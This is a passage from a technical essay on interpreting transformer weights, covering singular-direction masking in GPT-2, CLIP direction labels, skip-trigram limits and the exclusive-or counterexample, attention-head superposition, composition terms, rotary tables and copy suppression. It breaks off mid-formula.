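A list of readable directions doesn't show which ones the model relies on. To find the ones it uses for a given task, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, decomposed every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, including the biases, and gave each singular direction a mask between 0 and 1. A mask of 1 leaves the direction unchanged. In the OV and MLP matrices, a mask of 0 replaces the direction's input with the input from a slightly altered prompt that has a different answer. In the QK matrices, a mask of 0 removes the direction. The researchers then trained the masks, with the weights frozen, to keep the predictions close to the original model's while using as few directions as possible.

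They did this for three tasks. In the first, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the second, it has to supply the right pronoun after an unfinished sentence such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't". In the third, it has to complete a year so that the year is later than one already given.

| Task | Directions removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Same top prediction |
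|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 91.3% | 79% | 70% | 77% |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 77% | 75% | 86% |
| Years | 95.2% | not given | not given | 33% |

Only the pronoun result is close to the original model's. Agreement is low for years partly because any later year is a correct answer, so the model can switch between them without making an error. Ahmad and colleagues also report that predictions stay closer to the original with the trained masks than when keeping the directions with the largest singular values, or random directions. This is evidence against the habit of reading only the first few singular vectors.

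One direction in layer 11 has a singular value of 22.1, more than twice that of the other pronoun-related directions they list, and its top out tokens are "herself", "Her" and "her". Its average activation is 0.755 in sentences about men and 0.774 in sentences about women, so it pushes towards feminine words about equally in both, and its trained mask is almost exactly 0. A direction in layer 10 with a singular value of 9.2 has a similar token list, but its average activation is −0.27 for men and +0.65 for women, and the masks keep it. Anyone looking only at the weights would take the layer 11 direction for the model's way of choosing "she". They could not distinguish it from the layer 10 direction, because the difference lies in what the heads attend to and receive.

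Ahmad and colleagues then replaced the activations of the pronoun directions with their averages for the other gender, and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. In sentences about men, "he" normally led "she" by 2.5 logits. After the swap, "she" led by 1.1, and 83.5% of the "he" predictions became "she". Doubling the change flipped all of them, and multiplying it by ten produced a lead of 24 logits. The amplified versions prove little, because adding a direction made of pronouns should move the logits of pronouns. The unamplified swap is much better evidence, because it shows that the normal variation along these directions is large enough to decide most cases.

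The masks also divided up known heads. Earlier research had found that head 6 in layer 9 attends to names and copies them. One direction in its QK matrix gives names an average score of +3.5 and action words such as "went" −4.4. Another direction also gives names high scores, often higher for the first mention than for later ones, and the strongest direction mainly picks out the first token of the text. These descriptions are plausible, but they are based on scores from the task's own prompts. Ahmad and colleagues tested the pronoun directions by swapping them and offer no comparable test for each of these labels. They acknowledge that singular directions need not match the steps of a computation, which could be spread over several directions. Their masks can keep or weaken a singular vector but can't rotate it, so the method would not find a better set of axes if one existed.

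### Labelling directions in an image model

CLIP is a model that places images and texts in a shared space, so that a picture of a dog ends up near the phrase "a dog". This lets researchers label a direction with phrases instead of single tokens. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) decomposes the OV matrices in the last four layers of a 24-layer CLIP image network. Each of these layers has 16 heads, and each head's OV matrix has rank 64, which gives 4,096 write directions in total. One is about red things ("red telephone", "scarlet reds"), another is about winter, and a third is about pairs, with labels as different as "comedy duos" and "two credit cards".

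Choosing the phrases closest to a direction is like reading its top tokens. Gentile and colleagues found that this gives very coherent lists that leave out much of what the direction contains. Adding more phrases hardly helped, because the new ones mostly repeated the old. For example, a direction for "a red apple" might get only phrases about apples. A standard algorithm that repeatedly picks the phrase closest to the part not yet explained rebuilds the direction much better, but its lists are less coherent. Their own method adds a bonus for phrases that resemble those already chosen, and does reasonably well on both coherence and reconstruction. A token list with one clear theme may likewise describe only part of a direction, and we can't tell how large that part is from how clear the theme is.

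A language model rated the coherence of the lists from 1 to 5. The method favours similar phrases, which partly explains any good ratings, and the main comparison is between labelling methods, so it doesn't show how random directions would score. Two other tests are more independent. Replacing the last layer's write directions with versions rebuilt from the labels hardly affected accuracy in classifying images, so the labels keep most of the information needed for this task. The researchers also searched millions of photographs for the ones closest to each direction. A second model judged that these photographs generally fitted the labels, although the labelling had not used any images.

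The strongest evidence comes from an intervention with a random control. In the Waterbirds test, the model must tell water birds from land birds in pictures that often show them against the wrong background. Gentile and colleagues used a language model to pick the directions labelled with background features, then set their singular values to 0. For the control, they set the same number of randomly chosen singular values to 0 and averaged five runs. A third version removed entire heads, based on an older method that labels whole heads.

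| Change to the model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the hardest group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Background heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing random directions does slight harm, so the improvement must come from the choice of directions, which was based on the labels. The advantage over removing whole heads is small, which suggests that many of these heads deal mostly with one subject.

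Other edits had smaller effects. Strengthening the directions relevant to a task and weakening the rest improved accuracy by 1.0 points on flowers, 0.3 on aircraft and 0.8 on textures, while random changes slightly reduced it. Suppressing directions labelled with violence or nudity, so that unsafe queries would retrieve safe content, raised the success rate for unsafe image queries only from 38.9% to 40.4%, compared with 62.3% for a version of CLIP trained for this purpose. Even when a direction is labelled accurately, editing it may not change the model's behaviour much, especially if the model represents the same thing elsewhere.

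### A guarantee from a nearly rank-one table

All of this evidence is statistical, but for a small enough task, a low-rank summary can also support a proof that the model is right. One example is a one-layer, one-head model that outputs the largest number in a list, like the models in the LessWrong tutorial on the transformer circuits framework. With 64 possible numbers, there are 64⁴, or 16.8 million, lists of four, and we could run the model on all of them. There are 69 billion lists of six, but the two tables would still have only 4,096 entries each.

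Suppose C_QK is one rank-one piece plus a small remainder. In the rank-one piece, each step up in the source number adds 2 to the attention score, whatever the destination. Suppose also that full attention to the largest number puts its logit at least 10 ahead of every other, and that full attention to any other number puts it at most 20 behind. (These figures are invented, and the argument leaves out position and the direct path.)

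If the largest number receives attention weight w, its lead is at least 10w − 20(1 − w), which is positive when w is more than 2/3. If its score exceeds each of the other three by at least g, then w is at least 1/(1 + 3e⁻ᵍ). So the answer must be correct when g is more than ln 6, or about 1.79. This still holds if the largest number appears more than once, because attention to any copy counts.

The remainder can reduce this gap. If none of its entries is larger than ε, it can lower one score by ε and raise another by ε, so a largest number that is d steps ahead of the next has a gap of at least 2d − 2ε. How many lists the proof covers depends on how well we know ε. Say every entry of the remainder is 0.1 or −0.1, in a random arrangement:

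| How we bound the remainder's entries | ε | Steps ahead needed | Lists covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking all 4,096 entries | 0.1 | 1 | 100% |
| Second singular value of C_QK | about 1.6 | 3 | 88.1% |
| Frobenius norm of the remainder | 6.4 | 8 | 62.9% |

The second and third bounds hold because no entry of a matrix can exceed its largest singular value, which can't exceed its Frobenius norm. The largest singular value of the remainder is the second singular value of C_QK. The model is the same in all three rows and answers every list correctly. The weaker bounds allow for the worst case, in which all the errors add up in one place, so they fail to certify lists that the model gets right.

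With 64 numbers, checking every entry is trivial, so there is no reason to accept a weaker bound. With 50,000 tokens, an exact check has to go through 2.5 billion entries, while both norms can be computed quickly from the thin factors. The shorter proof loses some coverage, and it loses least when the part left out of the summary is close to zero. A proof also needs a definition of the correct answer for every input, such as "the largest number in the list", and ordinary text provides no such rule for the next word.

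## What a list of skip trigrams leaves out

A head's attention weights at any position sum to 1, so one source token can gain attention only if others lose it. A skip trigram includes only three tokens, so it can't show how much attention the source token loses to other tokens. The proof about lists of numbers had to account for the attention that the largest number loses to the others.

### Competition for attention

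In the example "keep this in", the three tokens had scores of 4, 1 and 0, so "keep" had a weight of 0.936, and the head added about 2.8 to the logit of "mind". If a token with a score of 7 is inserted anywhere earlier in the text, the weight on "keep" falls to 0.047 and the head adds only 0.14 to the logit of "mind", although no entry for "keep", "in" or "mind" has changed in either table. If the new token's column in C_OV is all zeros, its only effect is to weaken the skip trigram.

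Writing s_j for the score of source j from the current token, the head changes the logit of out token c by

```
Σ_j exp(s_j) C_OV[c, t_j]  /  Σ_j exp(s_j)
```

The numerator has one term for each source, and each term depends only on the source, destination and out tokens (and position). A list of skip trigrams describes these terms. The denominator depends on every token in view. It cancels when we compare two sources j and k, so the ratio of their attention weights is exp(s_j − s_k) in any text. C_QK therefore determines how two sources divide attention between them, but not how much attention they get in total.

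Competition for attention also determines how much difference it makes to repeat a source. Suppose that only the first token of the text and the copies of some source get appreciable attention. If the first token scores 0 and each copy scores 10, one copy gets more than 99.99% of the attention, so a second adds almost nothing. If the first token scores 5 and each copy scores 0, one copy gets 0.7%, two get 1.3% in total and ten get 6.3%, so the effect grows almost in proportion to the number of copies.

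### The exclusive-or counterexample

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research devised a small task to show that competition lets a one-layer model do things that no set of skip trigrams can. The only strings are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model has to predict the fourth character from the first three. That character is the exclusive-or of the first two, so knowing only one of them leaves T and F equally likely.

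Two heads can solve the task. The table gives each head's scores from Q and its effects on the logits. Shlegeris used scores of 100,000, but 10 is enough.

| Source | Head 1: score | Head 1: effect | Head 2: score | Head 2: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | none | 10 | none |
| B | 10 | none | −10 | none |
| C | 0 | T +2.5, F −2.5 | 0 | T −2.5, F +2.5 |
| D | 0 | T −2.5, F +2.5 | 0 | T +2.5, F −2.5 |
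| Q | −10 | none | −10 | none |

After "ACQ", head 1 gives C an attention weight of 0.9999 and raises the logit for T 5 above the logit for F. Head 2 attends to A and adds almost nothing, so T gets a probability of 99.3%. After "BCQ", head 1 attends to B, while head 2 attends to C and raises the logit for F 5 above the logit for T. If D replaces C, T and F switch roles.

To see why skip trigrams can't do this, suppose each earlier character made a fixed contribution to the lead of T over F at Q. With x as the first character and y as the second, the lead would be

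```
L(x, y) = k + f(x) + g(y)
```

where k collects everything that depends only on Q. The functions f and g can take any values, and since they are separate functions, a contribution may also depend on position. Adding up the leads in pairs gives

```
L(A, C) + L(B, D) = 2k + f(A) + f(B) + g(C) + g(D) = L(A, D) + L(B, C)
```

For all four predictions to be correct, both leads on the left must be positive and both on the right must be negative, which is impossible. If the four strings are equally common, fixed contributions can't even get a lower loss than guessing. The leads of the correct answers add up to 0 over the four strings, so the average loss is lowest when every lead is 0. That loss is ln 2, or 0.69, compared with 0.007 for the two heads.

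This is unrelated to low rank. Each head in the table works with d_head = 1, because one number per token is enough for the keys and one for the values (1 for C, −1 for D and 0 for the rest).

Reading the largest entries of these heads would not help. In head 1, the highest score from Q goes to B, which promotes no out token, so it belongs to no skip trigram. The remaining skip trigrams are "C … Q → T" in head 1 and "C … Q → F" in head 2, with equal scores and equal strengths. They cancel when added together, so a reader would conclude that C has no effect.

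Patterns with two source tokens, such as "A … C … Q → T", would describe this task completely. But Shlegeris points out that longer patterns don't solve the general problem, because the softmax combines all the scores at once. For any fixed pattern length, a one-layer model with enough heads can compute some functions that patterns of that length can't describe. Even a single head can compute functions that skip trigrams can't describe. He used two heads because exclusive-or is a clear example.

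### The dispute over reading weights

Elhage and colleagues wrote that their expansion leaves all of a one-layer model's parameters "contextualized and understandable". Shlegeris takes this to mean that we can work out what a parameter does without learning more about the other parameters or the data. That isn't possible in his example, because we can't interpret a score of 0 for C until we know the scores of A and B, and which of them can occur with C.

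Shlegeris also describes a head that might arise in a real model. It attends to nouns in news articles and promotes related nouns. Its skip trigrams would be unhelpful in Python code, where the same words can have other meanings. The head could avoid this problem by attending to Python keywords and writing nothing. Someone reading its skip trigrams wouldn't learn that Python keywords suppress them. He doesn't claim that any model works this way, only that nobody should rule it out without evidence.

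Some invented scores show why the data matter. Several Python keywords, such as "class", "return" and "import", are also ordinary English words. Suppose the noun scores 4, each keyword scores 3, and everything else scores far less. In a news article that mentions "class" once, the noun gets 73% of the attention, but in a Python file with twenty keywords it gets only 12%. The keywords score lower than the noun and have zeros in C_OV, so they aren't at the top of either table. Someone looking for them could find them in C_QK, but to work out their effect would also need to know that twenty appear together in code and only one in the news.

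Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, replied that he sees the example as competition between skip trigrams. He uses the term for a pair of entries, one in the QK table and one in the OV table. He compares the QK entry to one protein's affinity for another. A protein that binds more strongly can block a weaker one, but biochemists still find it useful to say that the weaker one has an affinity. He had known that skip trigrams compete for attention, but had not realised that the competition could produce behaviour like this. He also said that the paper's phrase about independent skip-trigram models referred to the independence of the heads, not of individual skip trigrams. He planned to add a clarification, but the correction published with the paper concerns only its faulty diagram of how heads interact.

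Their larger disagreement is about how far an explanation should depend on the data. Shlegeris doubts any attempt to understand models without reference to their inputs, because he thinks their internals are closely tied to facts about the data. Olah agrees that researchers should use the data, but he worries about explanations that hold only for the data someone happened to study, because he wants to know whether a model will be safe in situations nobody has tried. A table of affinities predicts what happens in any mixture of proteins, whereas a list of which proteins block which in practice may fail in an unusual mixture. Olah recalls informally studying how language models do arithmetic by running them only on arithmetic expressions. Several components seemed to have clear roles, but on the full training data most of them did other things.

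The four strings show that a one-layer model is not, in general, a sum of bigrams and skip trigrams with fixed strengths, although many readers had taken the 2021 paper to say that it was. The paper's equations still hold. The two tables of every head, together with the direct path and the position terms, determine the logits for any text, and applying the formula above to heads 1 and 2 gives the right answer for all four strings. Pairing the large entries and discarding the denominator loses some of this information.

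### How well real models fit the description

Participants in REMIX, a research programme run by Redwood, looked into whether this matters for a model trained on ordinary text. Shlegeris summarised their results by saying that bigrams and skip trigrams describe the model "somewhat but not excellently". He gave no figures, and said he had seen no persuasive evidence either way on whether the approximation is useful in practice. His summary is a second-hand account of unpublished work, so it is weak evidence.

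No one appears to have published a figure for a one-layer language model since then. The nearest measurement is for learned features in GPT-2, where *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) reports that 5 to 25% of the examples containing a skip-trigram pattern also contained a distractor that draws attention away from the pattern's source token. In a one-layer model, one could replace each attention weight with its average for that pair of source and destination tokens over a large sample of text, and see how much the loss rises. The rise would measure what is lost by giving each skip trigram a fixed strength, although part of it would come from averaging over position.

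One researcher who replied to Shlegeris thought it clear that these models do more than skip trigrams, and listed some likely mechanisms:

- The attention score could fall with distance. "Keep" is a good clue for "mind" a few words later and a poor one a thousand words later.
- One skip trigram could take priority over another, so that the weaker one acts only when the source of the stronger one is absent.
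- A head could detect the type of text. Tokens such as " yield" or a line break with two tabs are far more common in code, and attending to any of them could raise all the words that are frequent in code, whatever the current token is.

The last of these is formally a set of skip trigrams, one for every combination of source and destination. That description would hide its purpose and how its effect levels off once the text contains enough code tokens. The list gives no measurements for any of its items.

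### Patterns spread over several heads

In the exclusive-or task, neither head can be understood without the other. Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan described something similar, which they called attention-head superposition, in one of Anthropic's 2023 updates. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions, with some interference between them. The three researchers proposed that attention heads can do the same with skip trigrams.

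Anthropic's researchers had found their evidence for superposition in small models trained on skip trigrams with a shared source and different destinations, like "keep … in → mind" and "keep … at → bay". They call these skip trigrams OV-incoherent, and the models spread each one over several heads. Once the researchers understood how two heads can solve the task exactly, they were no longer sure that "superposition" was the right word. The task had looked too big for the model only because they had measured its size by the number of skip trigrams.

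*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, by Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe, uses a task in which the destination token is fixed and the output depends on two source tokens. The inputs are integers from 0 to 11. Each sequence contains two signal tokens from 1 to 4, which may be the same, along with noise tokens from 5 to 11 and a final 0. At the 0, the model has to give the output assigned to that pair of signals. The order of the signals doesn't matter, so there are ten possible outputs. Two heads with d_head = 5 learned the task perfectly.

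Each head attends almost entirely to one token, chosen by a fixed order of priority. Head 0 attends to 2 if there is one, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. Head 1 usually learns the reverse order. Together they always attend to both signals. The token a head attends to can also rule out some pairs. For example, if head 0 attends to 3, the sequence can't contain a 2. Here is an idealised version of which outputs each head raises; the trained tables are less tidy.

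| Token attended to | Head 0 raises | Head 1 raises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (1,4) |
| 2 | (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (2,4) | (2,2) |
| 3 | (1,3), (3,3), (3,4) | (2,3), (3,3) |
| 4 | (1,4), (4,4) | (2,4), (3,4), (4,4) |

When a sequence contains a 3 and a 4, head 0 attends to the 3 and head 1 to the 4. The only output that both heads raise is (3,4). In head 0, the column for 3 in C_OV has no large entry for (2,3), even though that pair contains a 3. Only C_QK explains why, because it shows that head 0 never attends to 3 when a 2 is present.

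The task doesn't require any of this, as a researcher commenting on the work showed. A single head could attend equally to both signals, with each signal adding 3 to the pair that repeats it and 2 to every other pair that contains it. With a 3 and a 4, the pair (3,4) gets 4, (3,3) and (4,4) get 3, and no other pair gets more than 2. With two 3s, (3,3) gets 6 and the next best pairs get 4. Each signal gets half of the attention, which halves all these totals without changing their order. Since the totals are sums of fixed contributions, skip trigrams can do the task, unlike exclusive-or. It needs a head dimension of at least 4, which is enough to store each signal in its own direction.

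One of the authors later accepted this and said they were much less impressed by the work in retrospect. They added that two heads with d_head = 1, too small for the simple method, also solve the task, and that two heads large enough for the simple method still tend to use the ordering. The last result is the most useful for judging skip trigrams because it suggests that training can produce a solution based on competition even when fixed contributions would have been enough.

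The case for superposition is clearer in a toy model from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), where the number of true features is known. The researchers generated five artificial heads, each with random sparse attention patterns and a sparse random OV matrix, then trained a model to imitate all five by mixing them into two heads. The five features settled into a regular geometric arrangement in the plane formed by the two heads, much as ordinary features do in toy models of superposition. With dense OV matrices, the effect mostly disappeared. The small model received precomputed attention patterns and mixed them linearly, so the experiment leaves out the softmax and the competition for attention it creates.

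Evidence from real language models is more indirect. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) began as a search for attention-head superposition in how models recall facts. It often found many heads that seemed to do the same job on one kind of text, which may be redundancy rather than superposition, and it left finding a real example to future work. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a learned feature that is active in questions starting with "Which". Three heads in one layer each accounted for more than 10% of the feature's variance, and the layer's heads together moved the information from the earlier "Which".

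Jermyn and colleagues ran a broader test on an 18-layer model. They trained 100,000 features to reproduce a layer's output, and let each feature use any linear combination of the heads' attention patterns. When they tied each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The single-head features also more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. The researchers took this as moderate evidence for superposition.

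They then grouped the unrestricted features by the mix of heads each one used. If skip trigrams were a distinct kind of behaviour, they should have formed many small groups, since each moves only one piece of information, and copying should have formed a few large ones. The group sizes followed a smooth curve with no such division, so skip trigrams don't stand out as a natural unit, at least in that model.

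If one head's table can't be read alone, another option is to train a replacement attention block whose heads can be read individually. *Gated Attention Blocks* trains a modified block to produce the same outputs as the original from the same inputs, with a penalty on unnecessary attention. On OV-incoherent skip trigrams like Anthropic's, this placed each skip trigram in a single head. So far this has been shown only on toy data, where the researchers knew the skip trigrams beforehand.

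### A one-layer model that finds the indirect object

A more recent experiment at first looks like a practical version of the exclusive-or argument. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a bare version of the task about Mary, John and the drink, which Ahmad and colleagues also used. Each prompt consists of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and an end marker. The model then has to give the name that occurred once. With six names, there are 60 such prompts.

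A single head failed the task, putting about 50% probability on each of the two names in the prompt. Two heads in one layer, each with d_head = 4, got all 60 sequences right. Adhikari takes it as known that skip-trigram-like patterns can't do the task, and presents the result as similar in spirit to Shlegeris's argument.

But fixed contributions are enough if they can depend on position. Suppose a name in either of the first two places adds 5 to its own logit, and a name in the third place subtracts 5 from its own. After "Mary John John", the total is 5 for "Mary", 0 for "John" and 0 for every absent name. Two heads whose attention depends only on position can implement this, with one copying the first two names and the other suppressing the third. The trained model resembles this: one head's output pointed roughly along the sum of the two names' directions, and the other's along the correct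 name minus the incorrect one. A single head can't raise the logit for "John" from the second place and lower it from the third, because its column of C_OV for "John" is the same in every place and attention weights are never negative.

Adhikari also reports that the suppressing head attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two is correct. This may be true on average over the 60 sequences, but it can't be true of both sequences that start with "Mary John". The end marker's scores for "Mary" in first position and "John" in second are the same whichever name comes third. The ratio of the two attention weights is then the same too, so the head can't attend more to "Mary" in one sequence and more to "John" in the other.

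Without the position signal, fixed contributions can't solve the task, because the only information left is how often each name occurred. Suppose each occurrence of a name adds s to that name's score and o to every other name's. This covers the general case, because if contributions that differ from name to name could solve the whole task, so could their averages. The name that occurs once, which is the right answer, gets s + 2o, the repeated name gets 2s + o, and an absent name gets 3o. The right answer beats the repeated name only if o is greater than s, and beats an absent name only if s is greater than o.

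When Adhikari trained the two-head model without positions, it reached about 70% accuracy, which is too low to prove that it does more than add up fixed contributions. One scheme that only adds fixed contributions splits the six names into two groups of three. Each occurrence of a name adds 2 to every name in the other group, 1 to itself and 0 to the rest of its own group. When the single name and the repeated name come from different groups, as they do in 60% of the sequences, the single name gets 5 and no other name gets more than 4. No scheme of this kind can get more than 80% right, because among any three names at least one pair must fail for one choice of which name is repeated. Only an accuracy above 80% would therefore have shown that the model was using competition.

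## Reading heads in deeper language models

A head in the first layer receives token embeddings, plus a position signal in some models. A head in any later layer reads a residual stream that also contains the outputs of earlier heads and MLP layers. We can still multiply its matrices by W_E to get two tables of the usual size, but they show how the head would respond to token embeddings alone, which it never receives.

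The rank bound still holds because it doesn't depend on W_E. If X is any matrix with one column of length d_model per token, W_U W_O W_V X is still the product of a matrix with d_head columns and a matrix with d_head rows. Researchers can replace W_E with a better stand-in and keep the rest of the procedure, including the thin factors and the search by blocks.

W_U has a similar limitation on the output side. It gives only the head's direct effect on the logits, not the effect the head has through later layers that use its output. The direct effect may be most of what a head near the end of the model does, but only a small part of what an early head does.

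### Attention scores with more than one term

In an attention-only model with two layers of 12 heads each, a second-layer head reads a sum of 13 vectors at each position, one from the embedding and one from each first-layer head. This is true at both the source and the destination, so the attention score expands into 13 × 13 = 169 terms, only one of which is the ordinary C_QK. Elhage and colleagues call it K-composition when an earlier head's output affects the keys, Q-composition when it affects the queries, and V-composition when it affects the values.

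In GPT-2 Small, the input to a head in the eleventh of the 12 layers is a sum of 132 vectors: the embedding, the position vector, and the outputs of 120 heads and 10 MLP layers. The head's attention score pairs each of these vectors at the query position with each one at the key position, which gives 17,424 terms. The terms that pass through an MLP layer don't reduce to a product of weight matrices.

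The terms that involve only heads do. If an earlier head has the matrices W_O′ and W_V′, its K-composition with a later head gives the table

```
W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_O′ W_V′ W_E
```

This matrix also has rank at most d_head, since the chain still narrows to d_head numbers between W_Qᵀ and W_K. But each column now stands for a token that the earlier head attended to from the source position, rather than the token at the source position itself.

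Induction heads rely on such a term. Suppose the tokens so far are "said", "R", "alph", "left", "R", where the name "Ralph" is split into "R" and "alph". A first-layer head that attends to the previous token has copied information about "R" into the stream at "alph". If the table above has a large diagonal, the query of the last "R" matches this copied information, and "alph" gets a high score. If, for illustration, "alph" scores 9 and the other four positions score 0, "alph" gets 99.95% of the attention. A copying OV matrix then raises the logit of "alph". The entry for "R" and "alph" in the ordinary C_QK can be zero, so a search of its largest entries would miss this behaviour.

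The method works for any tokens, even ones that never occur together in ordinary text. Elhage and colleagues tested their induction heads on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the token after the previous copy of the current one. The weights are also consistent with this method, since both the OV table and the K-composition table of every induction head in the model had strongly positive eigenvalues, as one would expect if the OV table copies tokens and the K-composition table matches them.

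In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) object that a few strong directions can dominate the Frobenius-norm score that the 2021 paper used to find links between heads. Their projection kernel measures how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those another reads from, regardless of strength. Two 64-dimensional subspaces that share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular score 10, and two random ones in 768 dimensions score about 5.3 on average.

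In a two-layer attention-only model, Yamagiwa and colleagues' score was high only for the links from the two main previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The older score picked out just one of these links and gave fairly high values to many other pairs of heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues had to run the model on text to learn which heads were induction heads, so the weights confirmed only the links between heads.

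V-composition produces what Elhage and colleagues call virtual attention heads, in which one head moves information that another has already moved. The two-layer example has 144 of them, and the number grows rapidly with depth. Removing all of them hardly changed the loss in the small model they studied, but they expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

### A separate table for each distance

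Many newer models, including Llama 3.1, use rotary position encoding, which turns each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Let R be the d_head × d_head matrix that makes the turn for one step, rotating each pair of coordinates by its own fixed angle. The score between destination i and source j is

```
(Rⁱ q_i)ᵀ (Rʲ k_j) = q_iᵀ Rʲ⁻ⁱ k_j
```

The score depends on the positions only through the distance n = i − j. Substituting the embeddings gives one QK table for each distance:

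```
C_QK(n) = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ R⁻ⁿ W_K W_E = (W_Q W_E)ᵀ (R⁻ⁿ W_K W_E)
```

The rotation acts between W_Qᵀ and W_K, where the vectors have length d_head, so each of these tables has rank at most d_head. They all use the same queries and keys, so a program that searches the table for distance 5 only has to rotate the keys by five steps first.

The same two tokens can have very different QK entries at different distances. In the original design of rotary embeddings, the fastest pair of coordinates rotates by one radian per token and the slowest by about 0.0001. Suppose the query and key point the same way in one pair, and that pair contributes 5 to the score at distance 0. The fastest pair would then contribute 5 cos 3, or about −4.95, at distance 3, while the slowest would still contribute about 4.98 at distance 1,000.

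A skip trigram is supposed to hold at any distance, so one could look for it in the average of these tables over the distances of interest. The average of the matrices R⁻ⁿ is a d_head × d_head matrix, so the averaged table also has rank at most d_head. The pairs of dimensions that rotate quickly almost cancel out in the average, and the slow ones remain. The averaged table is only a rough guide, because softmax exponentiates the scores, so applying it to average scores does not give the average attention.

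### Joining split words in GPT-2's first layer

The first layer of a deep model has no extra terms from earlier heads, so its tables can be computed with W_E itself. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) used this to study how GPT-2 Small puts together words that the tokenizer has split, such as " sap" and "iens" for " sapiens". Earlier studies of this process, called detokenization, had mostly run models on chosen words.

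Their formula for the attention score extends the four terms for tokens and positions with two more from the query bias. Write e for a token's embedding, p for a position vector, and σ for the standard deviation that layer normalisation divides by. W is W_QK with the fixed parts of the normalisation folded in, and b is the query bias multiplied by the key matrix:

```
score = e_iᵀ W e_j / σ_iσ_j  +  p_iᵀ W p_j / σ_iσ_j
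      + p_iᵀ W e_j / σ_iσ_j  +  e_iᵀ W p_j / σ_iσ_j
      + bᵀ e_j / σ_j  +  bᵀ p_j / σ_j
```

The first term is the QK table with layer normalisation included. Fixing a destination token and sorting all 50,257 possible sources by this term gives results like these, where the numbers in brackets are ranks:

| Head | Destination | Sources near the top |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | "iens" | " sap" (1), "Al" (2), " al" (5) |
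| 4 | "iens" | " sap" (1), " Sap" (3) |
| 4 | "tarian" | "Liber" (1), " Liber" (2) |
| 7 | " Jackson" | " Peter" (1), " Jesse" (2), " Michael" (3) |

These are chosen examples, but Kamoda and colleagues also tested every destination token. They compared each head's ranking of the sources with counts of the tokens that come directly before the destination in a large collection of web text. Their measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Head 7 averaged 0.88, head 11 0.81 and head 6 0.79. Four of the 12 heads scored below 0.5: head 8 (0.44), heads 1 and 9 (0.40 each) and head 5 (0.29). Head 1 mostly gives its highest scores to copies of the destination token, which does not help join "iens" to " sap".

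The pieces of a split word are next to each other, so the head needs a preference for nearby tokens as well as a good table of token pairs. Two of the other terms produce this preference. The last term rises steadily with the source's position, which favours recent tokens because the causal mask removes everything after the destination. The second term oscillates but is also high close to the destination. After the softmax, the two terms put most of the weight on the nearest few tokens. In real text, head 7's average attention from position 500 followed this prediction closely, but head 1's did not, which Kamoda and colleagues attribute to its very large scores for matching tokens.

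The fifth term gives each source token a fixed advantage or disadvantage, whatever the destination. In head 7 its correlation with token frequency is −0.68, so rare tokens attract more attention. Removing this term changed the attention weights considerably, so looking only at C_QK without the query bias would miss part of what determines where the head attends.

GPT-2's position vectors have almost the same variance everywhere except at the first and last positions, so σ depends mostly on the token, and normalising the embeddings in advance is a good approximation. At the first position the variance is far larger, so the score is divided by a larger σ. This brings a negative score closer to zero, which can give the first token a higher score than the other tokens.

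This analysis concerns only QK, so it explains why the head at "iens" attends to " sap", but not what the head writes there or how later layers use that output to build the meaning of "sapiens". Kamoda and colleagues also don't explain how the model avoids joining neighbouring words that are already complete. Their method of separating tokens from positions requires a model that adds position vectors to the embeddings. In a model with rotary encoding, the natural table for split words would be C_QK(1), which covers neighbouring tokens.

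### Substitutes for the embedding

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so W_E has to represent the current token and also supply the direction for predicting it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) replaces W_E with an "effective embedding", computed by passing each token's embedding through the first MLP layer with attention removed, so that no other token affects the result. The MLP is nonlinear, but it still outputs one fixed vector per token, which can serve as a column of X.

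The raw embedding matters little once the first MLP has processed it. When McDougall and colleagues deleted it from the residual stream at that point, GPT-2 Small's average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

Elhelo and Geva use the same substitute in five of the six models they study. In the sixth, Llama-3.1 70B, they got better results without it. They give no rule for predicting which version suits a model, and choosing by results makes the method slightly less independent of the tests that support it.

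On the output side, some researchers apply the model's final layer normalisation to the head's output before multiplying by W_U. If the learned bias is ignored, this keeps the out tokens in the same order for each source. But it divides each source's column by a different number, which removes most of the differences in strength between sources. When the model runs, it computes the divisor from the whole residual stream rather than from one head's output.

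A more realistic substitute is the residual stream recorded just before the head of interest when the model runs with every token allowed to attend only to itself and the first token. McDougall and colleagues tried both substitutes for the keys of one head in layer 10, in cases where the head mattered most and its average attention to the chosen tokens was 0.21. Keeping only the part of each key input along the effective embedding changed the attention by a median of −0.09, while using the recorded stream changed it by −0.06. Neither is a close match, and recording the stream requires running most of the model.

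### A head that suppresses copying

The head in that test was L10H7, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, counting from zero. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression, and used two tables to test whether the weights implement it for the whole vocabulary:

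```
OV table:  W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)
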